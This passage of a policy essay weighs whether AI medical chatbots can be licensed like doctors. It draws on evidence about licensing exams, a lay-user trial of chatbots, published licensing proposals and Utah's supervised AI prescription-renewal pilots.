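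A certifier could instead copy the canons on schools and churches, and require approval where an institution puts its name behind a system or a company offers one for a reserved act. A hospital's chatbot and a product sold for drafting lawsuits would both need approval. The certifier would then have a particular deployment to examine and an organisation it could hold to its promises. A title rule could cover every other chatbot. These rules would still leave out the patient at home who asks a general chatbot whether to stop taking a drug, as the woman with epilepsy allegedly did. That patient's main protection would be a lawsuit. Gorsuch thought malpractice suits less dangerous to speech than Colorado's ban because a patient must prove an injury, but this also means a suit can protect patients only after someone is hurt.

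## Examining the speaker

Licensing boards try to prevent harm, while lawsuits can only compensate people for it afterwards. Before doctors or lawyers may advise people without supervision, the state requires evidence that they are competent and honest. Several health policy researchers want AI systems to go through a similar procedure. Whether that would work depends on what the procedure proves about people and whether the same can be proved about software.

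### The route to a licence

An American doctor first earns a degree from an accredited medical school. To accredit a school, inspectors judge its teachers, laboratories and hospital training once for all its graduates, which saves the licensing board a lot of work. Most students also take the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine, Step 2 clinical knowledge, and Step 3 the management of patients without supervision. After graduating, they work under supervision in a hospital for at least a year, and usually three or more, before practising alone.

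In most states a lawyer needs a degree from an accredited law school, a pass in the bar examination and a favourable report on character. Applicants list their past jobs, debts, arrests and lawsuits, and examiners look for signs of dishonesty, including omissions. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court stopped New Mexico from rejecting an applicant over old arrests, aliases and Communist Party membership, because a state's requirements must have a rational connection to fitness for practice. Almost no state requires supervised training, so new lawyers may take clients as soon as they join the bar.

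An AI model has no past of this kind to investigate. The nearest equivalent would be its developer's record, including whether the company has hidden faults or exaggerated test results.

The Supreme Court upheld this kind of gatekeeping in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Frank Dent had practised medicine for several years when West Virginia began to require either a diploma from a reputable college, ten years' practice in the state or a pass in an examination. The state board of health decided that his college, which taught eclectic medicine, was not reputable. Justice Stephen Field wrote for a unanimous Court that a state may set such requirements if they suit the profession and a candidate can meet them by reasonable study. He reasoned that few patients can judge a doctor's learning, which is in effect Goldman's novice problem.

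The diploma itself was often weak evidence at that time. In 1910 the Carnegie Foundation published a report by the educator Abraham Flexner, who had surveyed all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. He found that many had hardly any laboratory equipment or access to patients, and he recommended closing most of the 155. Dozens closed or merged in the following years, though some of these were already failing. All but two of the schools that trained Black doctors closed. The surviving schools taught a more uniform course, so a board could learn more from a diploma about what its holder had studied.

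### What the examination predicts

Passing an examination is useful to patients only if people who do well in it go on to treat them better. The best-known test of this comes from Canada, where licensing authorities added a clinical skills examination to the written papers in the 1990s. Candidates saw 20 cases played by trained actors while doctors watched and marked their performance. Three or four of the cases tested communication, for example with a dying patient who refuses treatment. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed all 3,424 doctors who took the examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 regulators had upheld 696 complaints against them, about three a year for every hundred doctors.

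Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication, roughly the distance between the top sixth of candidates and the bottom sixth, had 1.17 more upheld complaints per hundred doctors a year, a relative increase of 38%. The effect is real, but the score predicts little about any one candidate, since more than four in five of the doctors had no upheld complaints. Communication scores were also barely related to scores on the written papers, with a correlation of only 0.23 even after Tamblyn and colleagues corrected for the unreliability of both tests. A written test of medical knowledge therefore reveals very little about how a doctor talks to patients. The USMLE had its own test with actors from 2004, but its organisers suspended it during the pandemic and dropped it in 2021.

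Other researchers have found similar patterns. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked low marks in postgraduate examinations to later sanctions by the General Medical Council, the national regulator. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied supervisors' ratings of 9,340 American doctors. Those rated below target for professionalism and communication in their last year of training were more likely to draw complaints in their first year of practice.

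Licensing exam scores have been linked to patient deaths, a more objective measure than complaints. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) examined 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. The 2,525 doctors in charge had all graduated from medical schools abroad and taken the knowledge part of Step 2. After adjustment for severity of illness and for differences between doctors and hospitals, each extra standard deviation on the test, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. Using scores from all three steps, Norcini's group later found a reduction of about 5.5% in the odds of death across 196,881 stays.

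Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the later data with a method that separates the influence of doctors from that of hospitals. Across 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals, they found 6% lower odds of death for each standard deviation increase in score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%. About 27 in every thousand of these patients died in hospital. A 6% cut in the odds would lower that to about 25, or roughly one fewer death for every 600 patients. The study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which owns the USMLE jointly with the FSMB. It therefore has the conflict of interest that Goldman worried about, although its estimate agrees with the earlier ones.

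In the same analysis, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, after adjustment for examination scores and other factors. Foreign schools are not necessarily better, because these doctors had been selected a second time to enter American practice. But an American degree doesn't seem to guarantee much beyond what doctors must already show in the examination and hospital training.

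Nearly every doctor in these studies had passed, so the studies compare doctors who passed comfortably with doctors who barely passed. They can't show how many patients the people who failed would have harmed, and preventing that harm is the purpose of a pass mark. High scorers may also get jobs in better hospitals or have habits that would have helped their patients anyway. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed the literature for the General Medical Council, which was then planning a national examination. Only 24 of the 73 relevant papers contained any evidence on whether the examinations were valid. The reviewers accepted that scores correlate with complaints and some patient outcomes, but found no evidence that introducing an examination makes doctors better.

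### What the licence achieves

The strongest evidence that licensing itself saves lives concerns midwives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied 1900 to 1940, when 22 American states and at least a dozen towns and cities began licensing midwives. Most women then gave birth at home with one attendant, so deaths in childbirth were fairly directly connected to that person's skill. Because states adopted the laws in different years, the researchers could compare changes in maternal deaths in states that had just begun licensing with those in states that had not.

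Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%. About 700 women died for every 100,000 births at the start of the century, so that meant around 50 fewer deaths. Hygiene was improving everywhere, and states that passed licensing laws might have been improving faster. To check this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, which better hygiene should also have reduced. Those deaths showed no link to the licensing laws.

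The laws varied widely. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and required neither a diploma nor an examination, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required both. The 7 to 8% is an average over all these laws, so examinations can't account for all of it. The laws' supporters also didn't understand the problem especially well. Doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection behind about half of maternal deaths, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than mothers attended by trained midwives. Doctors were more likely to carry infection from one patient to the next. Licensing can apparently help patients even when its promoters have mixed motives and misunderstand the problem.

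The drawbacks of licensing are easier to see in ordinary jobs. Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't; Texas licenses opticians and Louisiana doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used such differences to estimate what happens when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody. Wages rise by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but employment falls by 29%. In their model, a fall in employment means the licence has made the job less attractive to workers, and a fall in total spending on the service means consumers are worse off. Multiplying the three estimates (1.15 × 1.03 × 0.71) gives about 0.84, so spending falls by roughly a sixth.

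Consumers did value licensed workers more, enough to offset 80% of the higher price. Overall, licensing still reduced the total benefit to workers and consumers from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss. Kleiner and Soltas warn that these figures do not apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extrapolated to such occupations, they found that licensing probably raises welfare. Their method also assumes that consumers can tell what a service is worth to them. That is reasonable for many jobs but doubtful for medicine, where the patient's inability to judge is the main argument for a licence.

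Licensing limits the number of human practitioners largely because training takes years, but once an AI model had passed, its company could run as many copies as its hardware allowed. Most of the cost would be a fixed sum for each approval, which a large company could spread over millions of patients and a small one could not.

### Why examinations work on people

A licensing examination asks a few hundred questions and draws a conclusion about thousands of cases that it never mentions. The statistics behind this are simple. If a candidate could answer a proportion p of all the questions in a field, the score on n randomly chosen questions will usually land near p, with a standard error of

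√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The Canadian written paper has 450 questions. If a candidate knows 70% of the field, the standard error of their score is about 2 percentage points, so the score will fall between roughly 66% and 74% 95% of the time.

The calculation holds only if the questions are a fair sample of the field and the candidate hasn't already seen them. The rest of the inference relies on common knowledge about people. A graduate who can explain a rare drug interaction has almost certainly spent years learning the common ones, because medical schools teach those first. The person who passes is also the one who later sees patients.

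An examination is weaker evidence of competence when the candidate is an AI model, because the model may have met the questions, or close copies of them, in its training text. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions in a field without having seen them, but has memorised a quarter of the test. It will get that quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 70%, and the certifier sees only the final score. Old examination questions and practice papers are all over the internet, and companies rarely publish a full account of their training data, so an outsider usually can't measure how much of a test a model has already seen.

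Scores also depend on the format of the exam. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, but patients don't provide a list of options. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that most of the models' apparent accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices. In a second test, language models and resident physicians each questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. The residents needed about seven exchanges, and the models about twelve.

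Test format affects newer models' results too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran 60 cases from an earlier study of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Six leading models averaged 82% with the original wording and between 79% and 84% when the format changed. But one of them, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored between 74% and 87% on the same cases, depending on the format. A certifier with an 80% pass mark could pass or fail that model by choosing the format.

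A model's skill can also differ sharply between tasks that look alike. In the same study, every model did better on cases that included measurements or test results than on cases that gave only symptoms, which are usually all a patient at home has. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 82.5% with measurements or test results and 65.8% with symptoms alone. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which simulates psychiatric consultations, the best medical model trailed trainees by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of competence. The best models beat human experts on expressed empathy, and graders also rated them higher on diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but the experts interviewed patients better. With human candidates, an examiner can usually assume that someone who chooses treatments well also knows how to take a history.

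Studies of emergencies disagree even more. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) put the comparable figure for psychiatric emergencies at 5.5%, although the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only about 53% of the time overall. The two studies used different cases, products and formats, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the medical subject matter. The psychiatric study's scoring software had also failed to read nine answers, and correcting this raised the rate of underestimated emergencies from 5.5% to 6.7%.

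### The Oxford trial

The gap between examination and practice is largest when ordinary people ask the questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 British adults one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

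When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse than these people at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

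In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone, largely because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), one participant with stomach pain didn't say where the pain was or how severe or frequent it was, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

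Participants left half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. When two users described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

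Neither licensing-style questions nor AI-simulated patients predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Simulated patients are therefore a doubtful substitute for real people in general, including in *MedRoundsQA*, though they may still be useful for eliminating bad systems before an expensive trial, as that paper suggests.

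The participants were not ill. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. But the participants had every relevant fact on the page in front of them, while a real patient has to notice which facts matter. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

All three models date from 2024, and current models are much better. OpenAI told The Star that its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. That addresses the first failure, missing information, but the figure comes from the company and doesn't measure how many patients ended up with the right answer. A better model doesn't automatically fix the second failure, because the patient still has to recognise good advice and act on it.

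The largest trial of newer systems tested an easier task. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 adult American users of the Google Health app to use one of three chatbots to prepare for a doctor's appointment. One chatbot had minimal instructions, and the other two led the user through a structured preparation. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the structured versions more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, and found all three similarly safe. People who used the structured versions also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The trial measured none of the things that went wrong in Oxford, since nobody had to reach a diagnosis, and it compared the chatbots only with one another. But it suggests that designers can get more out of a conversation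 with an ordinary user by structuring it.

Newer models still make dangerous mistakes in tests without real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable and most consistent answers, but all three models made major safety errors, mostly in acute cases. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that problems with structure and sensitivity became more apparent over several exchanges, when a model has to plan and react. No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with 2026 models, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

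### Proposals to license clinical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Generative AI fits that process badly, so *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing it in the way states license clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a related proposal in JAMA in April 2026 for systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each decision. Penn LDI has published outlines of both proposals.

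| | Bressman and colleagues (2025) | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The base model, with local approval by each health system | A particular model in a particular setting, such as a rural clinic |
| Examination | "AI national board examinations" for each predefined skill | All three USMLE steps and any relevant specialty examinations |
| Pass mark | A minimum threshold for each skill | The median score of recent human candidates, or better |
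| Supervised practice | A "residency" in an accredited centre | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in that setting, for example taking histories but not prescribing alone |
| Renewal | Annual rerun of updated tests, with reports on clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuing monitoring |

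The median is a low bar for AI, even though about half of recent human candidates would by definition miss it. Bean and colleagues describe 2024 models as already achieving nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations. An examination that every serious candidate passes can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. The mortality studies found that higher scores among human doctors went with fewer patient deaths, but a human score also reflects years of study, diligence and time spent with patients. Nothing suggests that a model which raises its score by a standard deviation will save the same number of lives.

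The median also depends on whom the certifier counts. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar examination, but the comparison group included many people retaking it after failing. Eric Martínez later estimated that GPT-4 would have placed near the 48th percentile among those who passed. Newer models would do much better, but a law that sets the pass mark at the median should still specify the comparison group.

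Bressman's group leaves the thresholds open, and its separate test for each skill is better suited to a candidate with such uneven skills. A model could qualify to interpret images but not to triage. But Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that the developer would get the licence for the base model, so the examination might leave out the instructions, tools and patients that help determine what the system does in use. The hospital committees in the proposal would catch some of the resulting problems, but a small clinic may not have a capable committee. Bergman told Penn LDI that for autonomous systems "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", and Bergman's group avoids the problem by licensing a system for one setting, though this requires many more licences.

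In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. But they think some central regulation will probably still be necessary, because someone has to evaluate each model's particular potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also call responsibility for errors a "thorny question" that remains unsettled. Finally, they note that medical boards are good at licensing people, but that it isn't clear anyone could build similar boards with enough expertise in AI. This last point matters most for the examination, because a board that can't write and protect its own tests will end up using tests that the developers suggest.

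In *Passing is not entrusting*, Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) ask whether correct answers on the certification exam for intensive-care doctors were ever good evidence that a doctor can practise independently, if a language model can also pass it. The Canadian research suggests that they were partial evidence, and that the rest came from training and from examiners who watched candidates deal with people. Someone certifying AI who copies only the written exams would be using the part of the process that suits AI least.

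Emanuel has also argued that supervision by doctors may make good AI worse. In an August 2026 essay summarised by Medical Economics, he and three co-authors, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, write that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats the two working together. If they are right, examining the AI by itself is fairer than examining it with a doctor. The examination would still need to include the patient, who has to supply the history and follow the advice with or without a doctor.

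Some advocates want states to act first. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a Texas think tank, would license a system by its role, informational or autonomous, and by the seriousness of the conditions it handles. It would also bar states from using the rules to protect human clinicians' incomes. That is a sensible precaution given the history of medical licensing, but the bill's categories depend heavily on separating information from advice, which judges have found hard to do.

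### An examination for AI

The evidence suggests that an examination for AI should differ from the one doctors take in three ways: it should use questions the model can't have seen, test the AI with real members of the public, and examine a specific, named deployment.

Keeping questions secret is harder with AI than with people. A certifier who tests a model through the company's service sends the company every question, and the company could use them to train the next version. The certifier would need either fresh questions for each test or a contract, with inspections, that stops the company from keeping them. The questions should be open-ended, since patients don't supply answer choices, and each case should be asked several times and in several wordings. If a model handles a case correctly 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row. Requiring five correct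 answers in a row would expose inconsistency that an average score hides.

The Oxford trial is a usable template for the second part. A certifier testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions could give volunteers cards describing patients who take lisinopril. One card might include a new pregnancy, in which the drug can seriously harm the fetus. Another might include an episode of swollen lips and tongue, after which a patient should never take the drug again. The volunteers would not know which facts mattered. The certifier would record whether the chatbot asked about them, whether it refused the renewal, and whether the volunteer understood what to do next. A control group would use a leaflet or call a pharmacist, because the licence should depend on whether patients do better with the chatbot than without it.

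The volunteers should include people who read poorly or know little about medicine. *CARE-Bench* cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. The number of volunteers matters too. With 600 responses in each group, as in the Oxford study, a trial can reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points. It would often miss a three-point difference, which could mean 30,000 more people getting the wrong answer over a million consultations. In the University of Oxford (2026) announcement of the results, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that the testing would be expensive.

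Finally, the certificate should identify exactly what was examined. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a November 2026 paper on clinical AI, recommends that an authorisation state the system's purpose, patients, place in the clinic's work, degree of autonomy and human oversight, and the institution responsible for it. The certifier should add the exact model version and the other parts of the deployment. To avoid repeating the whole examination for every clinic, the certifier could use the unseen questions to test each model version once and the trial with volunteers to test each kind of deployment. A clinic that installed the same product with the same instructions would need only a local check, but a company that let a chatbot approved for renewals advise on stopping drugs would have to submit it for a new examination.

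## Supervising a new speaker and widening what it may do

Even after examining a system with real volunteers, a certifier is still unsure how it will treat people who are ill, in a hurry or taking several other drugs. Hospitals and barristers' chambers have the same doubt about beginners, so they let them work on real cases while someone experienced checks the results, and they check less as the beginners do well.

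### Residency and pupillage

In American hospitals, a new resident (a doctor in training after medical school) first sees patients with a supervisor present. Later the supervisor need only be within reach, and eventually may only review the case afterwards. Supervisors decide how much supervision is needed separately for each task. A second-year resident may manage routine high blood pressure alone and still need someone beside her when she puts a line into a large vein.

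English barristers train through pupillage, which normally lasts twelve months. For the first six months, the pupil follows a supervisor to court and drafts documents for the supervisor to correct. In the second six, the pupil may take cases with the supervisor's permission. For their first three years after pupillage, barristers must practise where an experienced colleague is available to advise them.

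Independent professionals usually work within limits. Hospitals decide which operations each of their surgeons may perform, and some states let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's oversight only after several thousand supervised hours. These limits make up a person's scope of practice, which covers what they may do, for whom, and with how much supervision.

Supervisors don't usually count errors to decide whether a trainee may do more. Surgical training sets minimum numbers of operations, but only to make sure that residents get enough experience. A supervisor who has watched a resident handle twenty cases sensibly, and heard the reasons for each decision, assumes the twenty-first will go much the same way. That assumption is risky with an AI system because its skills are so uneven, so a regulator has to rely more on counting, as Utah's regulator has.

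### Doctronic's drug list and three phases

Doctronic and two state offices signed the agreement covering its chatbot in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries their signatures despite its title, lists 192 drugs that the chatbot may renew. They include lisinopril, statins, diabetes tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners, vitamins and melatonin.

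Besides controlled substances, the list leaves out injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a May 2026 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The last exclusion isn't strict, because the list includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and spironolactone, for heart failure, which doctors normally monitor with blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients on several listed drugs, including the blood thinner apixaban.

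To start a renewal, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software compares the name on it with their verified identity. If the pharmacy database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the request goes to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

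The agreement then reduces supervision in three phases:

- In phase one, doctors licensed in Utah review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the pharmacy has received it.
- In phase three, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement sets the number at the first 250 patients in total. The state has since adopted the stricter rule, and each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and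 flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

The change matters because 250 renewals spread over 192 drugs average little more than one per drug. Most requests would have been for a few common drugs, so many of the others would have reached phase two before a doctor had checked a single renewal. If the office now uses the agreement's nine drug classes as its groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before every drug has reached phase two.

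The agreement also lists the benchmarks for each phase. In phase one they are the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of them, and the approval rate is a poor measure of safety, since an AI that approved everything would score 100%. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any harm it learns of.

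### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Reviewers thought the AI was right to refer 69% of the cases it sent to a doctor and overly cautious in the other 31%.

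For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved it on the information available | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this was right | 19 |
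| AI referred the case and the doctor thought this was overcautious | 9 |

The 97% agreement rate is slightly inflated. Second doctors reviewed only the renewals that a first doctor had questioned, so their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the 66 that first doctors accepted, and had questioned 9% of them, about six more would have been in dispute. But second doctors approved about two-thirds of the renewals they reviewed, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

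The two requests in the third row are the most worrying. Without a doctor's review, the AI would have renewed those prescriptions although two doctors wanted to know more first. At that rate, 100,000 requests a year would lead to about 2,000 such renewals. Many would do no harm, since a doctor can want a blood test without having found that the drug is dangerous.

The nine overcautious referrals also carry a risk, because a patient who can't get a renewal quickly may run out of pills. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, notes that Doctronic arranged telehealth appointments for the patients it referred, and calls the results "very reasonable". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that state officials welcomed the caution and said they were in no hurry to reduce it. After about three months, the officials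 also acknowledged on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot that they had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

All of these figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who have the conflict of interest that Goldman warned about. The office reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months, and said the company had rated the risk from the system's disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards would protect ordinary users. The state has started an independent review of the company's data but doesn't appear to have published any findings.

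### Newer pilots

Legion Health's pilot, which covers refills of psychiatric drugs, has explicit pass marks. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a summary from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. After both stages, doctors review a random sample every month. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if the two companies count agreement in the same way.

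Nolla Health's system goes further than either, because it can start a treatment. In the pilot that began in October 2026, adults send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the system chooses from a short list of creams and gels for acne. It may not prescribe tablets or treat severe acne, and it must turn away anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them. Weekly reviews of a sample follow until the pilot ends in October 2027.

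| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start and renew acne creams and gels |
| First stage | 250 prescriptions in each drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Second stage | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| After that | 5–10% sample each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
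| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

The 95% comes from the office's FAQ, under which the system must also miss none of its "hard stops", the rules for turning patients away. The account in ASCO AI in Oncology differs in places, with two independent doctors approving each early prescription and later reviews taking place weekly and then monthly. In both accounts, the state can reverse course. A severe injury or a critical failure puts the system back under full review by doctors, as a hospital would do with a resident who made a dangerous mistake.

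By early October the state had also approved August AI, for refills, and Expect Fitness, which designs pelvic floor exercises, but neither had begun. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after launch. Its original twelve months ran out in October, and the office doesn't appear to have announced whether it extended them.

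On 24 November the office published a draft law for the legislature's 2027 session, though it calls the draft "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system makes suggestions and a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews its actions afterwards. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a provider evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. By these definitions Doctronic would be assistive in phase one and probably directive in phase two. Phase three is harder to place, because no provider would look at most of the renewals.

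### What a clean record proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. How safe is the system? Let p be the true proportion of renewals with a serious error. The chance that n renewals in a row contain none is

(1 − p)^n

If p were 5%, the chance of 250 clean renewals would be about three in a million, so a clean record practically rules that out. But if p were 0.1%, the chance would be 78%, so a clean record is hardly any evidence against an error rate of one in a thousand. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

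(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three". For 250 cases the limit is 1.2%. The next table applies the formula to Utah's numbers and to a system that handles 100,000 prescriptions a year.

| Reviewed cases, none with a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Serious errors a year at that rate |
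|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3.0% | 2,950 |
| 250 (Doctronic, one drug group) | 1.2% | 1,190 |
| 600 (Nolla, both stages) | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original two phases) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a certifier needs about 30,000 cases with no serious errors to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. If one serious error turns up, the number rises to about 47,000.

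Whether this is too strict depends on the damage an error could do. The wrong acne cream usually causes a sore face and has to be changed, so 100 cases may be a fair start for Nolla, provided the system reliably turns away pregnant patients, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. The certifier can also limit the number of patients in the next stage. After 250 renewals without a serious error, another 1,000 patients could suffer at most about 12, and doctors reviewing each renewal soon afterwards could catch some of these before they did harm. Utah's design is weakest at the next step, because the phase that follows the first 1,250 reviewed patients has no stated limit on numbers.

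The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that reviewers notice every serious error, and both assumptions are doubtful in Utah. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may cover far fewer than 250 patients. The American College of Physicians (2026), in a letter to Utah's medical board, warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, the limit after 250 apparently clean cases doubles to 2.4%.

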